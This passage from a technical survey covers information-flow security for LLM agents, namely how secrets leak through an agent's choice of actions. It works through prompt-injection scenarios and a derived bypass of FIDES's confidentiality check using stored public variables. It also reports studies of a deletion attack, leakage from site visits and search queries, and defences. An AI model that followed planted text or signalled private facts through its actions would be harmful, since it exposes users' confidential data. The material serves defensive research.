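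### Honest and hostile code

The split between server programs and browser scripts fits a distinction that Russo, Sabelfeld and Li (2009) draw in *Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code*. They say tools should track implicit flows in malicious code, because its author can exploit them. They observe that implicit flows in nonmalicious code are often harmless, because nobody can use them to leak secrets efficiently.

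The argument relies on the fact that a test with two outcomes reveals at most one bit, so leaking a 128-bit key takes at least 128 such tests, each with a visible result. A hostile programmer can do this with a short loop that goes through the key bit by bit, but an honest programmer has no reason to write one. For honest code, Russo and colleagues therefore proposed a middle course that combines explicit-flow tracking with a search for certain patterns in the program's control flow. They tried it on industrial code for secure logging and for cleaning up input, and reported strong guarantees without excessive false alarms.

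Hostile code can use control flow to evade a tracker. FlowDroid, a tool that scans Android apps for leaks of private data, originally followed only explicit flows. Its developers added support for implicit ones in 2013 to catch malware that disguises leaks with conditionals. *FlowDroid Now Supports Implicit Flows* (Eric, 2013) gives the example of an app that leaks the secret number 123 by sending the constant message "hello" 123 times, so that only the number of messages reveals the secret.

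Blocking explicit flows can also push attackers towards implicit ones. Staicu and colleagues mention scripts that try to find out whether a visitor is logged in to another site. Browsers stop scripts from reading the contents of another site's image, so these scripts measure the image's width instead. ChatGPT's leak through a choice among fixed web addresses followed the same pattern.

Code written by an honest programmer can also leak secrets through implicit flows. King and colleagues describe a function that compares a secret number with one supplied by the caller and prints "greater" or "smaller". One call reveals very little, but a caller who halves the remaining range each time can recover a 32-bit number in 32 calls. They also point to cryptographic software that reported the stage at which a decryption had failed, which could eventually reveal the private key. In both cases, the attacker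 only needs to choose the inputs and query the program repeatedly.

The efficiency argument also depends on the secret being large, as with a cryptographic key or a long document. The assistant's choice among four clinics reveals at most two bits, but those bits contain the part of the letter that the worker most wanted to keep from colleagues.

### An agent that reads an attacker's text

An agent does not fit neatly into either category, because the program can be trustworthy while part of its input is hostile. Costa and colleagues assume that the model, its standing instructions and the user's request are trustworthy, but that an attacker can plant text in tool results and see the effects of some tool calls.

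There are good reasons to treat such an agent as honest code. Attackers also supplied the input to the server programs that Staicu and colleagues studied, and taint tracking was enough to detect every known problem there. An attacker who plants text in an email has less control than the author of a hostile script, who controls each step, because the model may ignore or misread the text. Most familiar injections also try to copy data out, which is an explicit flow. Costa and colleagues' agent system, FIDES, adopts explicit secrecy, which they judge is enough, when combined with ordinary safety rules, to stop most practical injections.

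One reason to treat an agent as hostile code is that an attacker can add branches to its behavior without changing its code. An attacker who sends input to an ordinary server can exploit only the tests that its programmer wrote. An agent's model decides what to do next after reading the text in front of it. If the model follows planted text, that text can introduce a new condition on a private fact and assign a different visible action to each outcome. Explicit secrecy gives no protection here, because each of those actions may contain only public words.

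The hostile-code argument is stronger when planted text can reach the model that chooses the actions. Defenders can't count on attackers to keep preferring explicit flows once trackers block them, and the browser scripts suggest they won't. When no untrusted text can reach that model, the honest-code argument is reasonable for large secrets. Costa and colleagues go further, suggesting that a system can assume a disclosure was intentional if only trusted data influenced it. The clinic booking is a counterexample, since the worker asked for the calendar entry but never meant to tell colleagues the diagnosis.

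## What changes when a language model makes the choice?

An agent's controlling program has only a few conditionals, such as whether the model has written a tool call or a reply. The branches that matter occur inside the model, for example when it matches a diagnosis to a clinic as it writes the next call. Planted text can therefore add branches to an agent. Classical analysis requires a list of what each branch might change, and nobody can write that list for a language model.

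No one can yet reliably tell which parts of the context a model used to make a given choice. An application may tell the model which passages to trust but, as *AgentSecBench* (2026) notes, the model still reads everything as one sequence and computes its output from all of it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls the precise tracking of labels through a language model an open challenge. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds the problem of deciding which parts of a context should have their own labels. The cautious approach is to assume that each choice depends on everything in the context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the default, in which anything a model generates takes the combined label of all its inputs.

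The context label then acts as a program-counter label. In the formal language that Garby and colleagues designed for agents, code written by a model runs with a program-counter label at least as secret as the conversation that produced it. An ordinary program can lower that label when a conditional ends. A conversation has no such point, because the hospital's letter may influence every later choice once it is in the context. The label therefore stays raised until the letter is removed. The language has two commands for removing it. One lets the agent work in a temporary copy of the conversation and then return to the original, and the other empties the conversation.

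### The labelled loop in FIDES

FIDES, the system of Costa and colleagues, shows what the default means in practice. It divides the agent into a planner, which keeps the conversation and picks the next action, and a loop, which carries the action out. Every label has an integrity half (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality half (the permitted readers). The simplest version works as follows:

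1. The planner adds each new message to the conversation and combines the message's label with the context label.
2. The loop sends the conversation to the model and gives the model's reply the label of everything the model read.
3. If the reply requests a tool, the planner passes the request to the loop with one label on the choice of tool and a separate label on each argument.
4. The loop checks the request against a policy and stops if the check fails.
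5. The loop runs the tool. The result's label combines the labels of all the data the tool may have read, the choice of tool and every argument. Anything the tool may have changed gets the same label.
6. The result becomes the next message, and the cycle repeats.

The label on the choice of tool records what may have influenced the decision to call it. In this basic version, all the labels on a request are the same because the model wrote the whole request in one reply. Step 5 also applies this label to the tool's result. If the assistant checks a public weather forecast after reading the letter, the forecast is labelled for the worker alone, since the letter may have prompted the check.

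By default, the user's request counts as trusted and public. A secret in the request, like the divorce in the shopping example, is therefore unprotected unless someone gives the request a stricter label.

### The two policies

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for step 4. The integrity policy lets a consequential call go ahead only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy applies to calls that send data and checks the channel's readers against the label of the argument being sent.

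Kolluri and colleagues write both policies as upper limits on labels. A call *f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) passes if

label(*f*) ⊑ π_*f*, and label(*a*ᵢ) ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *a*ᵢ

where ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than" and each π is a limit set by the policy. For a call send(*R*, *d*), which sends data *d* to recipients *R*, the confidentiality policy limits only the label of *d*. It sets no limit on the choice of tool or on the choice of recipients.

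In their experiments, Costa and colleagues combined the policies so that tools that send email or create calendar events could run if the data was suitable for the people who would read it, or if the agent had chosen the tool in a trusted context. If the hospital's letter counts as trusted, the combined policy allows the clinic entry and would even allow one that copied the diagnosis. The confidentiality policy matters on its own when the context also contains untrusted text, or when a system does not treat trusted disclosures as intended.

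### Which of the four channels do the labels cover?

Suppose the basic planner has read the letter and the confidentiality policy applies alone. The policy then does more about the four channels than one might expect:

| Channel | Effect of the confidentiality check |
|---|---|
| Which harmless argument the agent picks | Blocks the entry. The model wrote "Quayside Clinic" with the letter in its context, so the words carry the letter's label. |
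| Which tool it calls | Blocks either tool if the call sends text that the model wrote, but ignores the label on the choice itself. |
| How often it acts | Blocks each such call, so colleagues have nothing to count. |
| Whether it acts | Has nothing to check if the agent stays silent, but blocks the entry that would have made the silence informative. |

Costa and colleagues prove only explicit secrecy, a property that permits implicit flows. The basic planner still blocks many of these flows because it cannot distinguish between words the model copies from secret data and words it chooses because of that data, so it labels both as secret.

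The exceptions are calls that send nothing the model wrote. For example, a tool that marks the worker as absent may take no arguments, so the confidentiality policy has no argument to check. The more advanced version of FIDES has another exception.

### Hiding results in variables

The basic planner blocks even the staff lunch after reading the letter, so the advanced version keeps restricted data out of the model's context. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context's, the planner stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which leaves the context's label unchanged. It does this field by field, so an email's date may stay visible while its body is hidden.

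The model can use the variable's name as an argument in a later call. Just before the call, the planner replaces the name with the stored value and attaches the value's label. The assistant can file the letter in the worker's private folder without reading it, then post the staff lunch while its context is still public. To act on the letter's contents, the assistant must either open the variable, which raises the context label, or query a quarantined model about it. The answer goes into another variable with a label at least as restrictive as the letter's.

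Attaching the stored label creates a gap. Imagine that the worker has not supplied a list of clinics, so the assistant has to look them up:

1. Before opening the letter, the assistant asks a public web directory four questions, one for each condition. The answers are public but untrusted, so FIDES stores them in four variables. The model knows which variable answers which question.
2. The assistant opens the letter, and the context label shrinks to the single reader {worker}.
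3. The assistant calls a calendar tool that takes one argument, and supplies the name of the variable for blood cancers.
4. The planner replaces the name with "Quayside Clinic" and attaches the stored label, which permits everyone to read it.
5. The confidentiality check looks at that label and allows the call.

Colleagues now see the entry that the basic planner would have blocked. The choice of tool is labeled {worker}, but the policy never checks that label. The loop later marks the calendar as readable only by the worker, but the entry is already visible by then.

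This example is deduced from the published algorithm and policy. Costa and colleagues do not report such an attack. The example is consistent with their theorem because the assistant copies nothing from the letter. It also works if the letter is untrusted and contains planted instructions about which variable to post. The combined policy from the experiments would allow that call too, because a public argument satisfies it. Enforcing the integrity policy as well would block the call. The choice of recipient can leak information in a similar way, since an agent could send the same stored public newsletter to any of four colleagues, depending on what the letter says.

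The limits that Kolluri and colleagues define could close both gaps if the policy also limited the label on the choice of tool. Everyone who can see the call would then have to be allowed to read whatever influenced the decision to make it. After opening the letter, the assistant could not show colleagues anything, even words that were already public.

The published tests provide little evidence about this problem. Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. With its policies enabled, FIDES stopped every attack that violated them, but the planner in these tests hid data only because it was untrusted, not because it was secret. The results do show how much a rising context label reduces task completion. With OpenAI's o1 model and policy checks switched on, the basic planner completed 17% of the messaging tasks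 and 38% of the banking tasks, while FIDES completed 54% and 56%.

### Is noninterference the same as a ban on later public calls?

Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because they considered noninterference too restrictive. They argue that enforcing it would essentially mean banning any call that may write public data after any call that may read a secret. This rule is simple, and it does enforce noninterference under the right conditions.

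We assume for now that the model is deterministic, as Costa et al. do in their proofs. In two runs that differ only in the contents of the letter, the model reads the same text until a secret enters the context, so it makes the same calls and opens the letter at the same step. After that, neither run makes a call that colleagues can see. Colleagues therefore see the same actions in both runs, and none of the four channels carries any information.

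The argument assumes that the decision to read does not depend on a secret. This is true if the agent decides from public text alone, but outside events can make it false. For example, if the hospital writes only when something is wrong and the assistant goes quiet as soon as a letter arrives, its silence reveals that something is wrong.

The rule includes the word "may" because checking the inbox for a letter has to count as reading a secret even if the inbox is empty. If an empty inbox left the context public, the assistant would post the staff lunch, and colleagues could infer from a missing lunch entry that a letter had come. The FIDES algorithm is cautious enough because it labels a result by everything the tool may have read. The version that Costa and colleagues tested is less cautious because it labels the individual items that the tool returns. The rule also assumes that colleagues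 can't see a blocked attempt, and that the agent doesn't carry the secret into a later session that starts with a public label.

The rule forbids the clinic booking, answering a customer after checking a confidential price list, and searching the web for a term found in a private design. It allows tasks whose public steps can all come first, such as downloading published papers and then comparing them with a private project. It also allows tasks whose later steps reach only permitted readers.

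Costa and colleagues' claim is too strong, though, as a statement about noninterference in general. An assistant satisfies noninterference if it reads the letter and then posts the same lunch entry whatever the letter says. The basic planner has to block that entry only because labels can't show that it is independent of the letter. An agent can also read a secret in isolation and keep acting in public, as FIDES does when it stores the letter in a variable without inspecting it. The ban should therefore begin when a secret can influence the model that picks the visible calls, which may be long after a tool first reads the secret.

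*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a working version of this idea called ELBA, in which the agent acts by writing small programs in Haskell. An existing security library keeps a "current label" for each computation, which rises with every read and limits every later write. A program can also hand a task to a sub-agent in a separate computation. The sub-agent's label rises as it reads, but its answer comes back as a sealed value, and the parent's label doesn't change unless the parent opens that value. Unlike a quarantined model, the sub-agent may call tools, within the limits of its own label.

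The library tracks both secrecy and trust, but Zhou and colleagues tested a rule about trust: an agent that reads untrusted data drops to the privileges of the data's source. They simulated the worst case by making sub-agents carry out any planted instructions they received. With the rule on, ELBA resisted all 735 attacks with each of four models. The agents also completed fewer user tasks, for example 351 instead of 523 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 312 instead of 557 with Opus 4.8. The same mechanism would enforce a secrecy rule, but that rule would block different calls, so it could reduce task completion by more or less.

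### Noninterference for a random agent

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of an agent with the same letter may differ. A difference between two traces therefore no longer proves a leak, and the definition has to compare probabilities instead. Gray proposed such a definition for computer systems in general. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) restates it as the requirement that the public part of a run give no information about how likely different secret parts are.

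Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, adapt the idea to agents and allow a small tolerance. Let *E*(*c*, *s*) be the probability distribution of everything the agent sends out, in order, when the secret is *s* and the rest of its context is *c*. In slightly simplified notation, the agent satisfies their definition if

for every *c* and all *s*₀ and *s*₁: *d*(*E*(*c*, *s*₀), *E*(*c*, *s*₁)) ≤ δ

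Here *d* measures how far apart two distributions are, and δ is the tolerance. Total variation is a suitable measure. It is half the sum of the differences in probability over all possible outcomes. Suppose the assistant books the right clinic 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Between a blood-cancer letter and a thyroid letter, the probabilities of the Quayside entry and the Ashgrove entry each differ by 0.9, and the probability of no entry is the same, so the distance is (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9. A colleague who considers the two letters equally likely, and who knows how the assistant behaves, would guess the right letter 95% of the time.

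Smaller leaks are harder to notice. If an assistant adds a joke to the calendar after 60% of bad results and 50% of good ones, the distance is 0.1. The colleague would learn little from one run but a great deal from a long series of runs with the same secret.

The ordering rule also works for random agents. It achieves δ = 0 under the assumptions above because both runs draw their actions from the same distribution until a secret enters the context, and neither acts visibly afterwards. Li and colleagues do not claim that their own system, PACE, meets the definition for any δ. Just before each tool call runs, PACE checks for recorded paths by which protected data could reach it. This check ignores control dependence, so it finds no path when a secret only determines which call the agent makes. Observers may also learn something from the calls that PACE refuses.

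Garby and colleagues prove a version that has no tolerance but exempts runs that do not finish, including runs that a failed check stops. Each visible outcome has a probability under each of the two secrets, and the definition holds if the larger probabilities for all the outcomes add up to at most 1. For the two clinic letters, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9, so the assistant does not meet the definition. Suppose instead that a check stops every run with a bad result, while every run with a good result posts the lunch entry. The lunch entry is then the only visible outcome, the sum is 1, and the definition holds, even though a missing lunch entry reveals a bad result. Garby and colleagues also bound such leaks by showing that the total variation distance between finished outcomes is at most the average probability of not finishing under the two secrets.

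### Carrying the context label into the shell

FIDES checks a call before it runs, which works for tools with predictable effects, such as sending an email. Many agents also use a shell, a text interface for running programs on a computer. One shell command can start several programs that read files and contact websites in ways the command's text does not reveal. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, built a shell that watches these effects as they happen. Its label for a running command is

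shell label = context ⊕ variables ⊕ files ⊕ sites

where ⊕ combines the labels of the agent's context, any hidden values that the agent has put into the command, every file that the command opens and every site that it contacts. Flowsh holds back the command's file changes until the command ends, and then checks them against the final label. It checks network requests before they leave, because it can't recall them. Even a request that only fetches a page counts as sending information.

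Flowsh always includes the context in the label, so it does not have the gap left by stored public values. If the assistant reads the letter and then fetches Quayside's public home page, the request carries the letter's label even though the address contains nothing secret. A policy that requires the site to be a permitted reader will block the request. Flowsh also stores labels with files, so a secret saved in one session is still labeled secret in the next.

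This caution causes more over-tainting. Flowsh treats a file as read if a program merely opens it. If a command writes a harmless file and then opens a secret one, Flowsh labels the harmless file secret too.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with the model GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 of their own office tasks and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of shell work. They ran each task three times. In one setting, an ideal approver ruled on every action that a system could not show to be safe. In the other, there was no approver, so Flowsh blocked such actions. They also ran two systems for comparison: an unrestricted shell, and a simpler system that labels the agent's context but can't analyze what happens inside shell commands.

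| Tasks and system | Completed with approver | Approvals per completed task | Completed without approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, unrestricted shell | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% |
| Office tasks, context label only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% |
| Office tasks, Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench, unrestricted shell | 77.5% | 9.7 | 77.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, context label only | 67.8% | 9.4 | 21.3% |
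| Terminal-Bench, Flowsh | 67.8% | 0.4 | 61.8% |

Seeing which files and sites a command actually uses thus removes most approval requests, especially in ordinary programming work that involves few secrets. Without an approver, Flowsh also blocked the planted attacks in all 40 runs where one reached a model. All 51 succeeded against the unrestricted shell. The attacks tried to overwrite protected files or send out private data, but none tried to signal a secret through a choice between harmless commands.

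The low number of approvals also depends on a permissive policy. Like the combined policy for FIDES, it lets the agent send a secret anywhere as long as everything that influenced the request is trusted, so all 15 runs that used secrets but only trusted data finished without an approval. If those runs had contained honest leaks like the clinic booking, the policy would not have required approval for them. Without an approver, Flowsh completed only 6 of the 27 office runs that combined secrets with untrusted data, compared with all 24 of the others. With an approver, it completed 21 of the 27, at about 2.5 approvals each. Kim and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also catch disclosures in trusted contexts, probably with more approvals and fewer completed tasks, but they did not measure this.

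Asking people for more approvals would help only if they could judge the requests. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests, and they leave open whether Flowsh's extra information leads to better decisions. Implicit flows make requests even harder to judge, because a request to fetch a clinic's public home page looks harmless unless the approver also considers which page the agent would have fetched if the letter had said something else.

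## Have agents been shown to leak through their choice of actions?

Yes, agents have leaked private facts this way in experiments with public or invented data. Observers learned the facts from the records an agent chose to keep, the sites it visited and the searches it ran. In some of these experiments the agent also copied private words into its actions, so not all of the leak came from its choice of actions.

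### Records the agent declines to delete

Shim and colleagues devised an attack in which an agent reveals a secret by leaving text unchanged. In their example, Jane's agent has access to Mark's mental health diagnosis, which his ex-wife, Emily, wants to know. Emily sets up a shared page that mixes true statements about Mark's health with invented ones, and asks the agent to delete whatever doesn't match its records. The agent deletes the invented statements, and Emily learns the diagnosis from what is left.

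The flow is implicit because Emily wrote every line on the page herself and the secret only determines which lines remain. The attack can only confirm her guesses, so it can't reveal a condition she didn't include among her candidates. It also needs no prompt injection, since Emily makes an ordinary request that the agent mistakes for routine cleanup.

Shim and colleagues ran the attack three times in each of 105 simulated scenarios, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model. They used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to judge which sensitive records had leaked. They tested five existing defences, all of which rely on a language model to detect privacy risks, and their own system, FlowSeal. They also measured how often the agent completed harmless tasks under each defence.

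| Defence | Records leaked by the deletion attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Consent prompt, version 1 | 54.7% | 75.9% |
| Consent prompt, version 2 | 75.6% | 44.7% |
| Consent prompt, version 3 | 69.7% | 60.7% |
| General privacy prompt | 67.7% | 56.8% |
| Model that filters outgoing messages | 54.2% | 25.1% |
| FlowSeal | 2.3% | 72.4% |

The consent prompts came from an automated search that improved attacks and defences against each other. Version 2 makes the agent check who is asking, request consent from the person the data is about, and wait for an answer. It held leakage to 1.9% when an attacker impersonated that person. But the procedure starts only when the agent recognises a request for information, and a request to tidy a page doesn't look like one.

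These rates may include some explicit flows, because the judge counted a record as leaked no matter how the agent disclosed it. Explicit flows did occur in a smaller trial on real Gmail and Notion accounts, which held fictional patient details. In a trace from that trial, Emily's page also contained an instruction to copy the exact diagnostic wording, and the agent followed it. The researchers counted only facts that the agent wrote out word for word, so the leak rates of 34.7% under an existing checker and 0% under FlowSeal don't measure what leaked through deletion alone. In the simulations, Shim and colleagues tested two other agent models, but only against a different attack.

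### What FlowSeal changes

FlowSeal moves the decision about what to share out of the agent's conversation. Someone first registers the sensitive records, whom they concern, and who may receive them. Code between the agent and its tools intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It allows calls to approved recipients and stops calls to banned ones. For any other recipient, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed text and returns a single word, "safe" or "blocked". That model never reads Emily's message, so her story about a clean-up can't affect its answer.

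Unlike a context label, the separate model is meant to distinguish text that depends on a secret from text that doesn't. The researchers tested its importance by replacing its verdicts. When every verdict was "blocked", the agent completed no harmless tasks, partly because the simulated data owners ignored every request for permission. A related attack, which asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, leaked 24.9% of records when every verdict was "safe", up from 0.5% with the model's own verdicts. Shim and colleagues prove a confidentiality theorem for FlowSeal, but the theorem does not cover this model's mistakes.

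FlowSeal also reduced legitimate sharing. When the data owners were willing to consent, agents using FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of the requested records, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four of the other defences. Agents using FlowSeal also asked for consent less often.

Its success against deletion may be partly due to how the tools work. In the published traces, the agent edits a shared page by submitting text for it. If a clean-up works the same way, the call contains the true entries that remain, and the separate model can match them to the records. If the tool deleted entries by number, the separate model would have only a number to judge.

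FlowSeal allows calls that only read data without this check. Opening a web page presumably counts as reading, and a research agent may open dozens of pages to answer one question.

### The sites a research agent visits

Some people run research agents on their own computers to keep their questions private. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, tested what an internet provider could still find out. The provider in their tests can see the names of the sites the agent contacts, the order and timing of the visits, and the amount of data, but not full page addresses, page contents or the user's question. They assume the user has no VPN or similar service and the connection doesn't hide site names.

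The attacker first runs a similar agent on other questions and records which sites it visits. The attacker then gives a language model five of these questions with their lists of sites, adds the list from the victim's agent, and asks the model to reconstruct the victim's question.

In the main test, the agent GPT Researcher visited about 70 sites for each of 20 public test questions. GPT-4 compared each reconstruction with the original on several scales from 0 to 1. The reconstructions averaged 0.77 for having the same goal, 0.735 for needing the same kind of source and 0.52 for matching the specific subject. On a harder set of questions, the averages were 0.585, 0.615 and 0.43.

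These numbers measure similarity, so 0.77 does not mean that the attacker recovered 77% of the questions. They also start well above zero, at 0.345 for the goal and 0.41 for the kind of source when the attacker had 2% of the sites, or one or two per question. The attack is best at finding out roughly what someone wants to know and why.

For this observer the leak is purely implicit, because other people chose the sites' names and the question only determines which sites the agent visits. Adding visit times brought no consistent improvement. The score for the goal fell to 0.725, while a separate rating of overall similarity rose from 0.415 to 0.455. Full page addresses raised every score, but an address can contain the agent's search terms, so that version includes some explicit flow. Mohammadi and colleagues had found almost nothing in network records whose addresses gave no hint of the topic,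 which fits with site names being the main signal here.

Jeong and colleagues also tried to profile users over time. They used invented people, each with 32 traits, and had an agent carry out three to five requests per person in each of seven sessions. For most people, the attacker's guesses scored above 0.7 on 12 to 14 traits, with a maximum of 19. With three sessions, the usual range was 6 to 10.

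Health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90) scored highest. An attacker who always guessed "insured" and "not a veteran" would probably score well too, so much of this may reflect how common those answers are. The researchers had also deliberately worked five of each person's traits into the requests. Traits they left out scored lower, though often still above 0.5.

They tested two defences:

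- **Decoy questions.** The agent researches other questions at the same time, so the observer sees a mixture of sites. One decoy lowered the score for the goal from 0.77 to 0.61, and five lowered it to 0.565. Decoys made the attacker noticeably worse at guessing traits related to work, but barely affected most others.
- **Fewer sites.** With a tenth of the sites, the score for the goal also fell to 0.61 and the score for the subject fell from 0.52 to 0.395. A model's rating of the agent's final report hardly moved, from 8.55 to 8.54.

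Making fewer visits seems better than adding decoys, since decoys take extra time and traffic, while most of the original visits contributed little to the report. Neither defence comes close to hiding the question. Jeong and colleagues consider a VPN or an anonymity network the only robust protection. However, a VPN lets its provider see the visits instead of the internet provider, and the paper lists VPN providers among the possible observers.

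### Searches that reveal more together

A search service has access to more information than an internet provider because it receives the text of every query. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) studied agents that combine a company's private documents with web searches. The observer in their study reads all of an agent's web queries in order, but not the documents or the agent's answers.

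Suppose an agent searches twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at a shop called Lee's Market. It finds the answer, 15%, in a private document and then includes that figure in a search on another subject. No single query reveals that the shop's traffic grew by 15%, but someone who saw all three could guess it. Gurung and colleagues call this the mosaic effect, a term lawyers and intelligence agencies already used for the way harmless pieces of information become revealing when combined.

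The leak is partly explicit, because the agent copies the figure from a private document, and partly implicit, because the order of the searches connects the figure to the shop.

The researchers built 1,001 tasks from documents about fictional companies and tested six models on them. A model playing the observer recovered all or part of a private fact in 9.7% of runs with Gemma 4 31B, which leaked least, and 42.9% with GPT-OSS-20B, which leaked most. When the observer had to state a private fact in full without being told what to look for, it succeeded in 2.3% to 14.6% of runs.

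Agents would probably leak less in ordinary work than in Gurung and colleagues' study. The researchers wanted tasks that tempt an agent to reveal private information, so they discarded many questions whose trial searches didn't include the private value. Their observer also sees every query from one task, with no one else's queries mixed in.

They compared defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B:

| Version | Runs that leaked | Tasks solved |
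|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.0% | 48.7% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 25.5% | 44.5% |
| Filter for names and similar terms seen in private documents | 11.6% | 48.8% |
| Filter for all names and similar terms | 3.8% | 42.5% |
| Training for accuracy alone | 51.8% | 59.3% |
| Training for accuracy and privacy | 6.5% | 58.1% |
| Training for both, plus the filter for all names | 1.1% | 52.6% |

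Training for accuracy alone made the leak worse because the agent ran about twice as many searches. The privacy instruction worked mainly by making agents search less. Its effect varied widely between models. It cut the leak rate from 9.7% to 1.9% with Gemma 4 but had no effect with StepFun-3.5-Flash.

The privacy training penalises a search for what it adds to earlier ones as well as for what it reveals alone. Let *P* be a classifier's estimate of the probability that a set of searches leaks something. Let *w* be the agent's latest batch of searches and *W* its recent searches including that batch. The penalty is the largest of three numbers:

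max(0, *P*(*w*) − 0.5, *P*(*W*) − max(*P*(*W* without *w*), 0.5))

Suppose the latest batch of searches scores 0.3, the earlier searches score 0.4, and all of them together score 0.8. The penalty is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, even though neither part looks risky by itself. When Gurung and colleagues penalised only what each batch revealed by itself, 15.1% of runs leaked instead of 6.5%.

Much of the leak came from copied words. The original model named the company in 42.9% of its searches and included a percentage in 17.3%. After privacy training, these shares fell to 16.8% and 5.3%, although the agent ran more searches. The success of the filters also suggests that copied words mattered, but it doesn't show how small the implicit part of the leak is, because removing the company's name also removes the clue an observer needs to interpret the other searches.

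### Live shopping sites and commercial agents

Roh and colleagues came closer to everyday use by sending agents to the real Amazon and eBay with details of invented shoppers. They ran 180 tasks with two agent programs and three OpenAI models, and used a judge model to mark each action that revealed a detail the task didn't need. With GPT-4o and a program called Browser-Use, the judge marked 905 clicks and other navigation steps on Amazon as referring directly to such a detail, compared with 182 pieces of typed text. On eBay, the same combination produced fewer such steps (28) than pieces of text (58).

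The judge knew the private details in advance and also read the agent's stated plans, which a shopping site can't do. It found that many clicks matched a private detail, sometimes one as mild as a preference for Bluetooth. These matches don't show that Amazon could have worked out the details. A single run also can't establish that the details caused the clicks.

In a small trial with 13 invented shoppers, telling the agent to ignore irrelevant information raised the rate of revealing actions from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing the irrelevant details before the agent starts is safer, because a fact the agent never receives can't affect its actions. With Browser-Use, removing them also raised the share of tasks completed from 73.4% to 99.4%.

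Roh and colleagues also checked three commercial agents by hand, using ten prompts. Perplexity's Comet leaked information explicitly, by pasting large parts of users' messages, including an invented history of abuse, into other companies' search boxes. They saw no irrelevant details in the actions of Brave's AI browser or OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, though they could easily have missed a revealing pattern of clicks in such a small inspection.

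None of these studies reports a case in which someone learned a real user's secret from an agent's choice of actions. The closest example is the ChatGPT leak through fixed web addresses, which affected a product in public use. Real cases could go unnoticed, because a site operator or internet provider can study its own logs without the user knowing.

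## Does fixing the plan before any data is read remove implicit flows?

In the experiments above, the agents chose each action after reading private material. A planner can prevent this by writing out every tool call in advance, from the user's request alone. Under a few assumptions, this removes implicit flows if the plan is a plain list of calls. If the plan contains conditions or loops, a secret can still determine which steps run. Implicit flows also return if the planner can revise the plan after seeing results.

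Designers of fixed plans mostly aimed to stop planted text from giving an agent new things to do, rather than to remove implicit flows. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide for developers, describes the agent's control flow as "locked in" before the agent encounters hostile input, but adds that this does not secure the data that passes from one step to the next.

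### A plain list of calls

Suppose the planner reads public text *p* (the user's request and the tool descriptions) and makes random choices *r* as it writes a list of *n* tool calls. Each argument is either a literal written by the planner or the name of an earlier call's result. An executor makes the calls in order and fills in the named results. The only model that may read a result is a quarantined one, which returns a value and can't call tools.

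Now compare two runs with the same *p* and *r* but different secrets.

1. The planner has seen no secret, so it writes the same list in both runs.
2. Both runs begin with the first call on the list.
3. If both runs have made the first *i* calls, both make call *i* + 1 next, because the executor looks only at the list to find it.
4. Both runs stop after call *n*.

By induction, the tool names, their order, their number and every literal argument are the same for both secrets. They match for every value of the randomness *r*, and *r* doesn't depend on the secret, so their probabilities match too. Under PACE's definition, the distance between the two distributions is therefore 0.

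That leaves the named results. Here is the clinic booking as a plain list:

```
letter := read_letter()
clinic := quarantined_model("Which clinic treats this?", clinic_list, letter)
add_to_calendar(clinic, "Tuesday, 10:00")
```

The agent makes these three calls regardless of what is in the letter, but the calendar still shows a different clinic for each diagnosis. The fixed plan replaces a choice between four actions with a choice between four values, which the system can track with a label. The quarantined model read the letter, so its answer has the letter's label, and an ordinary confidentiality check blocks the third call.

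Checking values in this way is enough when the plan is a plain list. Such a plan has only one path, so explicit secrecy and noninterference are equivalent, and even a taint tracker that ignores conditions can enforce noninterference if its labels are correct.

The proof assumes that every call succeeds. If a call fails on some letters and the executor then stops, colleagues may see no entry where another letter would have produced one. The proof also does not account for timing, although a quarantined model may take longer to process a long letter and so delay the entry. The check on named results could also leak information if a message's label depends on its contents, because the system might then block a call in one run and allow it in the other. Checking the whole list before the run, with labels fixed in advance, avoids this.

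The proof also covers only the calls the agent makes, not what happens inside the tools. If a tool accepts a shell command or a web address as an argument, a named result passed as that argument can determine what the tool does. A tool may also be another agent that makes its own choices.

### Which tasks can a plain list do?

Costa and colleagues give a definition that answers this. A task *t* comes with a set *D* of possible contents for the data its tools can reach. Let ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) be all the sequences of tool calls, each ending in a reply to the user, that complete the task when the data is *d*. The task is data-independent if

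⋂ ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over every *d* in *D*

In words, at least one sequence of calls completes the task whatever the data is. In the paper's examples, two calls that pass the same named result count as the same call, even if the result's contents differ.

Sending a colleague the three latest emails is data-independent, because the agent can pass the emails on by name. Sending a summary is too, if a quarantined model writes it. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails contains a meeting request is data-dependent, because whether the agent should make that call depends on what the emails say. The clinic booking involves both kinds of decision. A plain list of calls can handle the choice of clinic, as shown above, but it can't skip the booking when the result is normal.

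Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark by hand:

| Tasks | Data-independent | Data-independent with a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
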